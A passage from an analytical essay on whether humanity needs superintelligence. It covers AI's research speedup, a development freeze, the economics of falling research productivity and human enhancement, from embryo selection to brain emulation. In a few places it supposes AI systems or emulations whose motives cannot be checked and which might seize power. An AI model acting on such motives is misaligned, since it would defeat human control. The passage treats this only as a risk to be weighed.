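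But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, which engineers can test fairly quickly. Perhaps this code is hard to write because it has to fit into a large existing system. If so, AI may struggle in messy settings even where feedback is fast, and may struggle more in a biology laboratory, where the setting is messy and feedback is slow.

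Mistakes also do less harm in mathematics. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on October 6. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A similar error in a theory of disease might not be discovered until a clinical trial had failed.

However, experimental sciences contain many problems whose solutions computers can check. For example, researchers can compare a predicted protein shape with known structures, and in some fields simulations can replace most experiments. AI's success in mathematics should carry over best to fields where computers can check the answers. A fair test of how far it carries over elsewhere would be to have AI systems predict experimental results in advance and compare their accuracy with that of experts in the field.

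### What would a freeze leave?

Keep The Future Human quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size, refined further but not made bigger, could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth." GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was far weaker than today's systems, so if Webb was anywhere near right, AI could power a good deal more growth even if governments stopped it at its late-2026 level. But he was talking about growth, and an economy can grow for decades by putting existing knowledge to better use.

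If AI development stopped short of superintelligence, AI's value for research would depend on how much of the work it could do. If it handles half of each project instantly and for free, researchers finish twice as fast. If it handles 90 percent, they finish ten times as fast. The last few tasks AI learns speed up research the most, so stopping development slightly too early could give up much of the possible speedup.

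A survey of 101 people at OpenAI suggests that the gain there is nearer the bottom of that range. The median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If sixty people with agents are worth a hundred without them, agents raise each person's output by about two thirds. This estimate rests on guesses by people who build the product, and agents are unusually strong in their field. The same gain across all of science would be remarkable, but it would not by itself turn thousands of years of work into decades.

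OpenAI researchers also complained about the agents' research judgment and credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's models, but said that its coding agent had helped generate key insights for the next version. One of them had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. Under a freeze, that advantage would last, and the pace of progress would still depend on human ideas.

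Maintaining a freeze at this level would also take effort, because AI already helps build its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the estimate is even roughly correct, governments would have to stop people from using permitted systems to design forbidden ones.

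### Is the middle ground too thin?

Critics of these proposals could object that AI general enough to deliver the benefits would already be superintelligence. Aguirre's composite systems are general and highly capable as a whole, even though no single part is both. Drexler expected his collection of services to reach superintelligent levels. A million fast copies of a human-level system would probably qualify as a collective superintelligence.

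AI short of superintelligence could still pose much of the danger, and some of Aguirre's own points support this objection. He says that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or capability tends to raise the other two, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Even a seemingly narrow task like driving requires broad knowledge of the world to do reliably enough. In early 2025, he thought tool AI was probably manageable as long as it stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of the time, but AI has since advanced well beyond them. Carlsmith expects even AI short of superintelligence to be strongly superhuman in important domains, and so to raise some of the same safety problems.

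One reply is that copies of a system share its weaknesses. If a system can't design a useful test of AI, a million copies will produce a million useless tests that people have to sort through. On present evidence, adding copies helps most where a quick check can pick out the good attempts, as in mathematics. This reply may soon be out of date. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, is "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

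A stronger reply is that humanity can pursue most of these goods one at a time. A collection of systems could be far better than any biologist at biology without being any good at military strategy or political persuasion, so it would not be better than experts at nearly everything, however many copies ran. This reply works if the good requires only a few kinds of expertise. Treating a disease may require only a few, but keeping civilization safe for thousands of years probably requires many, since it involves politics and every dangerous technology at once.

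Drexler thought a collection of AI services could become superintelligent and people could still use it as a set of tools. If he was right, superintelligence could be necessary without anyone having to build an autonomous agent. The drafters of a treaty against superintelligence would have to decide whether to include such services. If the treaty banned any system or group of systems that far outperforms experts at nearly everything, it would rule out Drexler's services once they were good enough. If it banned only agents, it would permit them, and inspectors would have to establish that a very large collection of cooperating programs was not behaving as an agent.

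## Would research by humans alone come to a halt?

Without AI or brain enhancement, people would still do science. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is necessary must believe that this science would fall far short of technological maturity. The best evidence for that belief is economists' finding that it takes more and more researchers to sustain a steady rate of progress. Whether research would stop depends mostly on how many researchers there will be.

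### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests this by dividing progress in a field by the research effort behind it. It estimates effort by dividing research spending by the typical pay of a college graduate, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

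Computer chips are the best-known case studied by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) in the *American Economic Review*. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 35 percent growth a year. Research effort rose more than 18-fold over the same period, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Depending on whose research counts, the fall ranges from 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide definition to 26-fold on the broadest.

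Average American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Yet from 1969 to 2009, research on better corn seed rose 23-fold while yields grew more slowly, so research productivity fell 52-fold. But productivity in cotton research rose if research on pests and weeds is also counted.

Drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend until it rose at the end of that period. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, then much less productive. The number of years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006.

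For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues measure growth in total factor productivity, roughly how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while this growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or by half every 13 years.

One possible reason is what the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge. Bloom and colleagues cite his 2009 finding that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams. He argued that people have to learn more and more before they can discover anything new. If reaching the frontier took a whole career, research would stop. Specialization delays this, because a team can know far more than any of its members. So does better teaching, which lets teenagers learn calculus that once occupied the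 best mathematicians in Europe. The later age at first patent suggests that researchers are moving toward the limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is.

### Are ideas getting harder to find, or just harder to use?

Total factor productivity can grow slowly even when inventors are doing well, because companies may fail to put inventions to use. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel without going any faster. Diminishing returns are only one possible explanation.

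Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, looked at the two steps separately, using records of all American companies with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per dollar of research had risen. In the late 1970s, a company that spent 10 percent more on research got about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it got 4.8 percent more. Companies whose patents grew faster also still had faster growth in sales per worker. The decline was in the growth that patents didn't explain.

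Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the slowdown in productivity growth to markets. It cites evidence that the most productive companies win customers from weaker rivals less readily than they used to. If that is the problem, governments could address it without new discoveries.

But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, and much of basic science never leads to a patent. Asterisk reports that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, which could mean either that markets reward good inventions less or that the inventions are less useful. The data also start too late to explain most of the decline. Of the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues measured, only a factor of 1.7 came between the 1980s and the 2000s. Fort's team may well be right about recent decades, but something else must explain the earlier decline.

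### Is science becoming less disruptive?

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. Their index is based on citations in the five years after a paper appears. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the original but none of the original's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA gets 0.62, because most papers that cited it didn't cite its references. But extremely important work can also be non-disruptive by this measure. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, on which much of modern computational chemistry depends, gets −0.22.

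A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 if anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that such entries produced the decline. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from one of the original charts, although the averages included them. They also checked 100 papers listed without references in a similar database and found that 93 had them. Such gaps are more common in older records, so the average score would fall as record-keeping improved, even if science stayed the same.

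Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a worse database. Of the 48 sampled papers that also appeared in the original study's database, 45 had their references properly recorded there. With the critics' statistical correction applied to the original data, the average disruptiveness score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is nearly the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

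*Nature* published the critique and the reply on August 12, 2026. VUB, the Brussels university where the lead critics work, says almost the entire decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says the decline remains large. The critique's published title is more cautious than either statement and says that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

The comparison with Nobel winners was meant to show that the remaining decline is large, but it also shows how fragile the index is. A missing reference list can raise a paper's score by about ten times the gap between average and Nobel-winning work. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether as a measure of innovation.

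Other studies have also found a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report one. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its co-authors. The studies are less independent than their number suggests, since twenty of them use the database that the critics' disputed data came from. But a few don't use citations. One of these analyzed the text of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

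Even if the decline is real, the number of breakthroughs may be holding steady. One of the studies on the list covered 41 million papers and found that the share of disruptive ones fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same. This fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that a similar amount of progress now takes far more work.

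### What happens if the number of researchers stops growing?

So far, more researchers have made up for falling productivity. A standard equation in growth economics shows what would happen if they no longer did:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. θ is a constant that reflects how well research works in general. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances.

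Multiplying both sides by βA^β turns the left side into the yearly increase in A^β:

yearly increase in A^β = βθL^λ

A has disappeared from the right side. If the number of researchers is constant, A^β therefore goes up by the same amount every year, forever. With A₀ for today's technology and g for today's growth rate, after t years

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + βgt

Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 3.4 for the American economy. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is three quarters. (This is Charles Jones, who also worked on the Bloom study.)

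If β = 3, λ = 1 and initial growth is 1 percent a year, a constant number of researchers would double technology in 233 years. The next doubling would take almost 1,900 years, and each one after that eight times as long as the one before. Technology would be about 7 times its present level after 10,000 years and 31 times after a million. At a steady 1 percent a year, it would grow 31-fold in about 345 years. So research would never halt, but progress would become extremely slow. Keeping growth at 1 percent would require 3 percent more researchers every year, which couldn't continue for long on a finite planet.

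If the number of researchers instead shrinks at a rate η, each year adds less to A^β than the year before, and the additions have a finite total:

(A_final/A₀)^β = 1 + βg/(λη)

If the number of researchers falls by 0.5 percent a year, the right side of the equation is 7. The cube root of 7 is about 1.91, so technology never reaches twice its starting level.

The table shows how much this depends on β, where a β of 0 means that progress never gets harder. The figures give technology as a multiple of today's level, assuming λ = 1 and current growth of 1 percent.

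| Number of researchers | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, after 1,000 years | 22,000 | 11 | 3.1 |
| Constant, after 10,000 years | about 3 × 10^43 | 101 | 6.7 |
| Shrinking 0.5% a year, final level | 7.4 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Shrinking 1% a year, final level | 2.7 | 2 | 1.6 |

If the number of researchers stays constant, progress depends heavily on whether ideas are getting harder to find. This matters much less if the number shrinks, because technology then levels off even if every researcher stays as productive as today. The level it would reach is uncertain. If the number of researchers fell by 0.5 percent a year, technology would level off at 1.9 times today's level, or at 2.5 times with Jones's other pair of values, β = 2 and λ = 3/4.

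### Falling populations

Jones thinks a shrinking population is a real possibility. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, but the average was 1.7 in rich countries and in China, according to 2019 United Nations figures. He calls the result of permanent decline the "Empty Planet," in which living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes. If the population fell by 1 percent a year, income per person would end up 60 to 90 percent higher than today. A society that waited too long to raise its birth rate could get stuck in this situation even if it then adopted the best possible policy.

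The population in this scenario shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, which would reduce eight billion people to one in about 4,600 years. Large projects would become unaffordable much sooner. After 500 years, technology would be almost 1.9 times as good as today, but only 8 percent as many people would be using it, so the world economy would be about 15 percent of its present size. That could rule out expensive projects like starflight, even if people knew how to carry them out.

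But permanent decline is a strong assumption. If the population fell by 90 percent and then held steady, progress would continue at a tenth of the speed, and technology would still grow 14-fold in a million years. In this model, research stops completely only if humanity dies out.

The decline may well stop before that. Jones mentions research suggesting that fertility could recover as the status of women improves. He also notes that groups with large families may become a larger share of the population, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If 1 percent of people belonged to a group growing by 2 percent a year while everyone else declined by 0.5 percent, that group would be half of the population in about 184 years. The group would keep growing like this only if most of the children also had large families, and many past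 groups have lost their high birth rates as they grew richer. Still, humanity would die out only if the decline continued in every group and every century.

The number of researchers can also grow while the population shrinks. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on the talent the world has missed because China and India were poor and women faced barriers to becoming inventors. With λ = 1, ten times as many researchers would reach any given level of technology ten times sooner, and AI that did the work of researchers would have the same effect. The third doubling of technology would be complete in about 1,700 years instead of 17,000. But the number of human researchers can't keep growing forever while the population shrinks, because at most everyone can be a researcher. For Our Posterity also cites an estimate that such temporary sources of growth account for 1.7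 percentage points of the American economy's 2% annual growth since the 1950s.

### What does this say about reaching the stars?

None of these figures directly measures whether people could settle another star or cure aging. Total factor productivity measures how efficiently an economy produces whatever people buy. It could triple because of better warehouses and software without any improvement in rocket engines, and engineers could build a starship without changing it much.

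β also varies greatly between fields. Bloom and colleagues estimate that it is only 0.2 for computer chips, compared with 7.2 for research on corn seed. If chips could keep following the equation, today's number of researchers would improve them about 33,000-fold in a century, although physical limits would probably intervene. By the same calculation, corn yields that start out growing 1.5 percent a year wouldn't quite double in a thousand years. Judging whether unaided science could reach a particular goal requires the β for the fields that matter to it, and nobody has measured one for starflight.

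Percentage growth is also a debatable measure. Bloom and colleagues admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title, and the OECD describes this choice of measure as the central issue in the dispute over their work. If β is below 1, as it is for chips, a constant number of researchers adds more to technology each year in absolute terms, even though percentage growth falls. But if β is above 1, as it seems to be for the economy as a whole, the absolute gains shrink as well. Drug research has the same problem, since companies needed far more effort to produce a similar number of drugs.

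It is better to judge a particular goal by how much more research it needs. If λ is 1, A^β is proportional to all the research people have ever done. With β = 3 and growth of 1 percent a year, that research equals about 33 years of work at today's level. A workforce that shrank by 0.5 percent a year would do another 200 years' worth before it disappeared, about six times as much as people have done in all of history.

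A civilization whose technology "never quite doubles" might still achieve a lot. If settling another star takes three times as much research as people have done so far, the shrinking workforce would finish in about 140 years. If it takes seven times as much, that workforce would never finish, but a constant one would in about 230 years. It is therefore doubtful that the growth figures alone can show that humans need superintelligence. They can't show the opposite either, because the model assumes that enough effort will solve any problem, and some designs may be too complicated for any group of human minds, however long they work.

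### How far can patience and better institutions go?

A civilization with a stable population could take its time with research. Even if it needed a hundred times as much research as people have done so far, a research workforce the size of today's would finish in about 3,300 years, provided civilization didn't collapse first. That is a small fraction of the millions of years humanity might survive.

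Better institutions would shorten the wait. If changes in funding, education or competition doubled θ, a constant workforce would reach every goal in half the time. A workforce shrinking by 0.5 percent a year would end up with 2.4 times today's technology instead of 1.9. These gains would probably be easier to get if Fort and colleagues are right that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back. Over thousands of years, however, institutions would probably get worse at times as well as better.

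The biggest problem with relying on patience may be that people forget. The equation assumes that knowledge lasts forever, but Jones cites evidence that the people of Tasmania lost technologies over thousands of years and that the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. If even 0.1 percent of technology disappeared each year, a constant workforce with β = 3 would bring technology to only about 2.2 times today's level, at which point new discoveries would just replace what was lost. If the loss were 0.01 percent, the limit would be 4.6 times. The economist Michael Kremer, who discussed the Tasmanian case, thought such losses were probably of limited importance for the world as a whole. Books and computers also preserve far more than memory can, but somebody still has to maintain them and know how to use what they contain.

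## How capable could enhanced humans become?

Even if the number of researchers stops growing, more capable researchers could speed up science. Proposed ways to enhance people include selecting embryos, editing genes, connecting brains to computers and simulating brains. Of these, parents can so far buy only embryo selection, and its effects are small.

### Selecting embryos

In vitro fertilization (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each one, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then implant the embryo with the best score. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* dates the first birth after this kind of selection to 2020. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes two companies, Genomic Prediction and Herasight, that help parents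 compare embryos' overall health, and Herasight also predicts IQ.

The expected gain in IQ, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

gain = 15 × δ × (1/√2) × M(n)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average of 100. δ is the predictor's accuracy among siblings. If two siblings' polygenic scores differ by one standard deviation, their abilities differ by δ standard deviations on average. The factor 1/√2 accounts for siblings varying less than strangers, since only about half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families. M(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average.

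Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed complete knowledge of the relevant common variants. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings. That corresponds to a δ of about 0.71, the value for a perfect predictor if genes explained half of the variation in IQ. With this δ, the formula reproduces their figures for 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 embryos. The last column uses a recent predictor instead, for which δ is about 0.45.

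| Embryos to choose from | M(n) | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with a 2026 predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.4 |

The recent predictor comes from *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), which tested it on 4,642 sibling pairs in Britain. The raw δ was 0.355, but this understates the relationship because the intelligence test had only 13 questions, and such a short test measures ability noisily. Correcting for this noise and adding a smaller American sample gives a δ of 0.448. Without the correction, choosing among ten embryos would gain 5.8 points.

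Even these figures warrant caution. The predictor is part of a commercial product, and the paper withholds the algorithm, so outsiders can't check its accuracy. One reviewer recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The siblings had European ancestry, and polygenic scores usually work less well for people of other ancestries. Predictors of cognitive traits also often lose much of their accuracy when they compare siblings, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out, though this one lost only about an eighth.

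IVF reduces the gain further because patients typically get about five embryos and some fail to implant. Gwern estimated that selecting among ten embryos with the best predictor available in 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points. But in a model based on two groups of real patients, the gain was only 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other.

A few points make little difference to one child, but they could matter to science if nearly everyone used the method. If every child gained 7.3 points and the spread stayed the same, about 4.4 times as many people would have IQs above 145. If only a tenth of children gained those points, that number would rise by about a third. Gwern doubts that more than about 10 percent of Americans would use IVF, because it is onerous.

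### Ten generations in a laboratory

If biologists could turn skin cells into eggs, a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Herasight considers such eggs a priority. But the expected gain grows so slowly with the number of embryos that choosing from even a thousand would add only about 15 IQ points with the 2026 predictor.

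Lab-grown eggs and sperm would matter much more if scientists used them to repeat the selection. Shulman and Bostrom describe this procedure, called iterated embryo selection, in four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Turn stem cells from those embryos into sperm and eggs, which would take six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes are large enough.

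Iterated embryo selection doesn't require anyone to be born between rounds, so ten generations might take five years instead of 250. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos each time would raise IQ by less than 65 points after five generations and less than 130 after ten. The real gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the useful genetic variation. These limits also assume a perfect genetic predictor of IQ. With the 2026 predictor, the limit for ten generations would be about 82 points, and the predictor would probably become less accurate as reproduction reshuffled the genes.

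The main technical obstacle is making healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by tsvibt, a blogger who works on human enhancement, explains that the cells need the right epigenetic state, which controls which genes are active. Biologists don't yet fully understand which state leads to healthy development or how to produce it. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm, but that would be only a first step toward ten reliable rounds of embryo selection.

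Parents might not want the result either. The process would probably need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the child would be less closely related to the people raising it. The EA Forum page also cites surveys in which 13 to 28 percent of people approved of genetic testing of embryos for intelligence. Opinion could change, as it did about IVF after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

However, someone who wants humanity to do without superintelligence forever doesn't need lab-grown eggs. If a population used ordinary IVF to choose the best of ten embryos in every generation, its average IQ could rise by as much as 73 points in about 250 years, even with the 2026 predictor. Almost everyone would have to agree to this for ten generations, which is hard to imagine, and the gains would shrink along the way. But 250 years is short compared with the thousands of years that unaided research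 might take.

### Do small effects keep adding up?

All these calculations assume that the effects of genes add together, which works well within the range of people alive today. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant objected that the effect of a gene variant depends on which other variants a person has. Others replied that additive effects explain most of the inherited variation. But a person with nearly every favorable variant would be far outside the data, and two variants that each help slightly might do harm together.

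Selective breeding has changed some traits a great deal. Breeders in Illinois have selected corn for oil content for more than a century, and the oil content is now far higher than in any of the original plants. Enhancing human intelligence faces constraints that breeding corn for oil does not, because a brain has to develop in the right order, stay stable and support a sane person.

Evolution provides another reason for caution. If a simple genetic change made people smarter without any drawbacks, evolution would probably have spread it already. But some of the old drawbacks matter much less today. For example, a brain that needed more food would have been a serious disadvantage during a famine, but it would hardly matter in a rich country. Evolution also hasn't removed all the slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries, so selecting against some of them might be enough to improve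 the brain.

IQ becomes meaningless at very high scores because it measures how a person ranks among other people. A score of 145 means doing better than all but about one person in 740. A score of 230 would be 8.7 standard deviations above average, far rarer than one in the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. No test could measure it, and nobody knows what such a person could do, so a gain of 130 points does not correspond to a specific amount of extra scientific ability.

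If everyone's IQ rose by 50 points, the average person would match someone who today is one in about 2,300. If the bell curve kept its shape, about 11 million people in a population of eight billion would have scores that the curve predicts for only one person today. That could transform research even if no individual was much cleverer than the best scientists in history. Such a population might count as a collective superintelligence if it was well enough organized. A single member probably would not, since even a person with superhuman general intelligence would not have time to become an expert in every field.

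### Editing genes

Selection is limited to genetic variants that the parents or donors already have, but gene editing could add others. In CRISPR, the best-known method, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a particular stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell changes the sequence as it repairs the cut.

To raise intelligence, scientists would need to make many edits at once. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 50 points would take 250 edits, and each one could damage the embryo. Scientists would also need to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can work with markers that merely tend to be inherited along with those variants, but editing a marker would not raise intelligence. SynBioBeta quotes Herasight as saying that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away."

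Editing the brains of living adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but doctors would have to deliver the edits to a huge number of brain cells, and many of the relevant genes act during childhood. As an optimistic ceiling, tsvibt suggests a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

A laboratory could avoid both selection and editing by building a whole genome from chemicals, with the best known version of every variant. Gwern estimated, based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, that a full human genome would cost about a billion dollars. A cell line with that genome could produce many children, but most would not be related to their parents.

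### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface reads signals from neurons, sends signals to them, or both. Some paralyzed patients use one to type or to move a robot arm. *SRG 4* summarizes Bostrom's reasons for doubting that interfaces will produce superintelligence. Surgery is risky, and healthy people already take in information efficiently through their eyes and ears. Understanding the information is the slow part, so a faster connection to the internet would help little.

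In his 2014 book, Bostrom doubted that people could download ideas from one another, because each brain represents ideas in its own way. But brains can learn to use unfamiliar signals, and tsvibt thinks connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, within one head or between two people's heads, would be more promising than connecting it to software. Nobody knows how to write software that does a useful part of a person's thinking from inside the brain, whereas neurons may be able to learn to use a new connection by themselves.

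When tsvibt surveyed the field in 2024, brain implants provided fewer than 10,000 connections, and a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded from, so adding a hundred times as many could do more harm than good.

### Emulating a brain

To make a brain emulation, scientists would scan a brain in great detail, work out how its cells behave, and simulate them on a computer. The aim is to make something that can do the same intellectual work as the original person, so they wouldn't need to predict exactly what that person would have thought next.

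Simulating a brain takes more than scanning it. Biologists mapped the wiring of a small worm with 302 neurons in the 1980s, but a wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is or how the cells change over time. tsvibt points out that scientists know something about what neurons in a human brain do in less than a second but little about processes that take more than five seconds, and thinking depends on both. If a simulation left out the slower processes, it would be hard to discover this by testing its parts, because nobody would know exactly what each part was supposed to do.

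Emulation would remove most of the limits on biological brains:

| | Enhanced biological brain | Brain emulation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | Depends on the computer | Depends on the computer |
| Size | Has to fit inside a skull | Can fill a data center | Can fill a data center |
| Energy | About 20 watts, which the body must supply and get rid of as heat | Depends on the power supply | Depends on the power supply |
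| Copying | Each person has to grow up and learn separately | Copies start with everything the original knew | Copies start with everything the original knew |
| Time between generations | 20 to 30 years | As long as it takes to find an improvement | As long as it takes to find an improvement |

Transistors switch about ten million times faster than neurons, and a one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains. Biological brains could be extended somewhat, for example by connecting a person to extra brain tissue in a vat, but biology could not come close to closing these gaps. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case about AI, argues that machine capabilities have no ceiling at the human level. The same is probably true of emulations, at least in speed and number.

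An emulation would still have the design of a human mind, however fast it ran. To improve the quality of its thinking, researchers would have to understand the brain well enough to redesign it. Experiments would be easier than with living people, because researchers could copy an emulation, change one copy and compare the two. But doing this to a conscious person would raise serious moral problems.

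Carlsmith counts an emulation as human only if the copying is accurate enough to preserve the person's motives, and otherwise treats it as AI. The first emulations might well fail this test. They could have human skills but distorted personalities, or start out more like infants, able to learn but without the original's memories. tsvibt expects the deep brain structures that shape emotion and desire to be harder to model than the cortex, because their cells vary more. An inspector enforcing a ban on superintelligent AI might therefore have no reliable way to check the motives of a program that reasons like a scientist and claims to be human.

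### Making people smarter before making AI smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to AI development, which would give people time to enhance their minds. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, which Carlsmith quotes, the two think today's humans should leave it to smarter people to "figure out alignment."

tsvibt favors a similar plan and sets a target for it: many people seven standard deviations above the average, a level that a bell curve gives to one person in a trillion. The reasoning is that alignment involves philosophical problems too hard for anyone alive to solve in the next few decades. But changing how people develop is risky, so tsvibt wouldn't aim any higher than the problem requires.

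Enhanced humans have an advantage over AI systems as alignment researchers because they start out with human motives. People would already need to know a good deal about aligning AI before they could trust an AI to solve alignment. AI could still play a smaller role. Carlsmith suggests that a narrow "scientist AI" might help develop brain emulation, so a civilization that permitted only limited AI could use it to help create enhanced humans.

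Enhancing humans so that they can make superintelligence safe is different from using them as a permanent substitute for it, because the plan still ends with building superintelligence. But if enhanced people were capable enough to make superintelligence safe, they might also be capable enough to provide many of its benefits themselves. In that case, much less would depend on whether humanity decided to build it.

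### Would the plan work in time?

A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 post by tsvibt, objects that an enhanced child born today would take 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher. If AI keeps improving at the pace METR has measured, it may leave no important problems for these children to solve as adults, unless governments halt its development.

In *New cause area*, tsvibt agrees that a pause is the top priority but says that humanity will still need a way out of it. Having enhanced researchers in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce existential risk by about a percentage point. That guess depends on how likely a pause is to last. Those ten years would make no difference if the pause were certain to collapse after 15 years, and little difference if governments could maintain it indefinitely. Faster enhancement helps most when a pause would last for decades but become more fragile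 every year.

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. tsvibt (2025) argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that enhancement would reduce the risk from AI, then collected the opposing arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 2* without endorsing all of them. Enhancement would speed up work that depends on difficult ideas more than work that depends on money or persuasion, so it would speed up theoretical AI research more than regulation. Regulation depends more on explaining the danger, negotiating and waiting for officials to be persuaded, and a few million brilliant young people can't do much to make older politicians think faster.

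Such research is also hard to police. Inspectors can look for large data centers, but a small group looking for a better algorithm may need only ordinary computers. A ban that works with today's researchers might fail in a population with thousands of times as many brilliant ones. But smarter citizens might also understand the danger better and design a better ban. Whether enhancement makes humanity safer depends on which effect comes first, and there is no good evidence about that.

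### Whose intelligence, and whose values?

If enhancement stayed expensive, rich families could turn their wealth into an inherited advantage in ability. tsvibt argues that everyone should have access to enhancement once early development is over, partly because restricting it to people of good character would be unfair and probably impossible. General access would reduce inequality between families, but it would also make people who want to build dangerous AI smarter. Inequality between countries might remain. If one government enhanced its population and refused to share the technology, a rival might rush to build superintelligence to avoid falling behind.

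Enhanced humans would also not necessarily be safe just because they are human. Carlsmith thinks people are comfortable with one another's motives largely because no individual has enough power to take over. The historical record of what people do when they could seize power and would probably succeed is not reassuring. A brilliant person in an ordinary body still needs food, sleep and allies, but an emulation with a million fast copies needs much less from other people, so its human origins may not provide much protection.

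Humans are also less willing than a well-designed AI might be to let others correct them or shut them down. Developers deliberately shape an AI's motives, but they could choose an emulated person's motives only by choosing whom to scan. It could therefore sometimes be easier to make a trustworthy AI than a trustworthy emulation. This objection is much weaker against embryo selection, because enhanced children would grow up slowly, in large numbers and among other people, and none would be far ahead of the rest.

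### Could people keep getting smarter forever?

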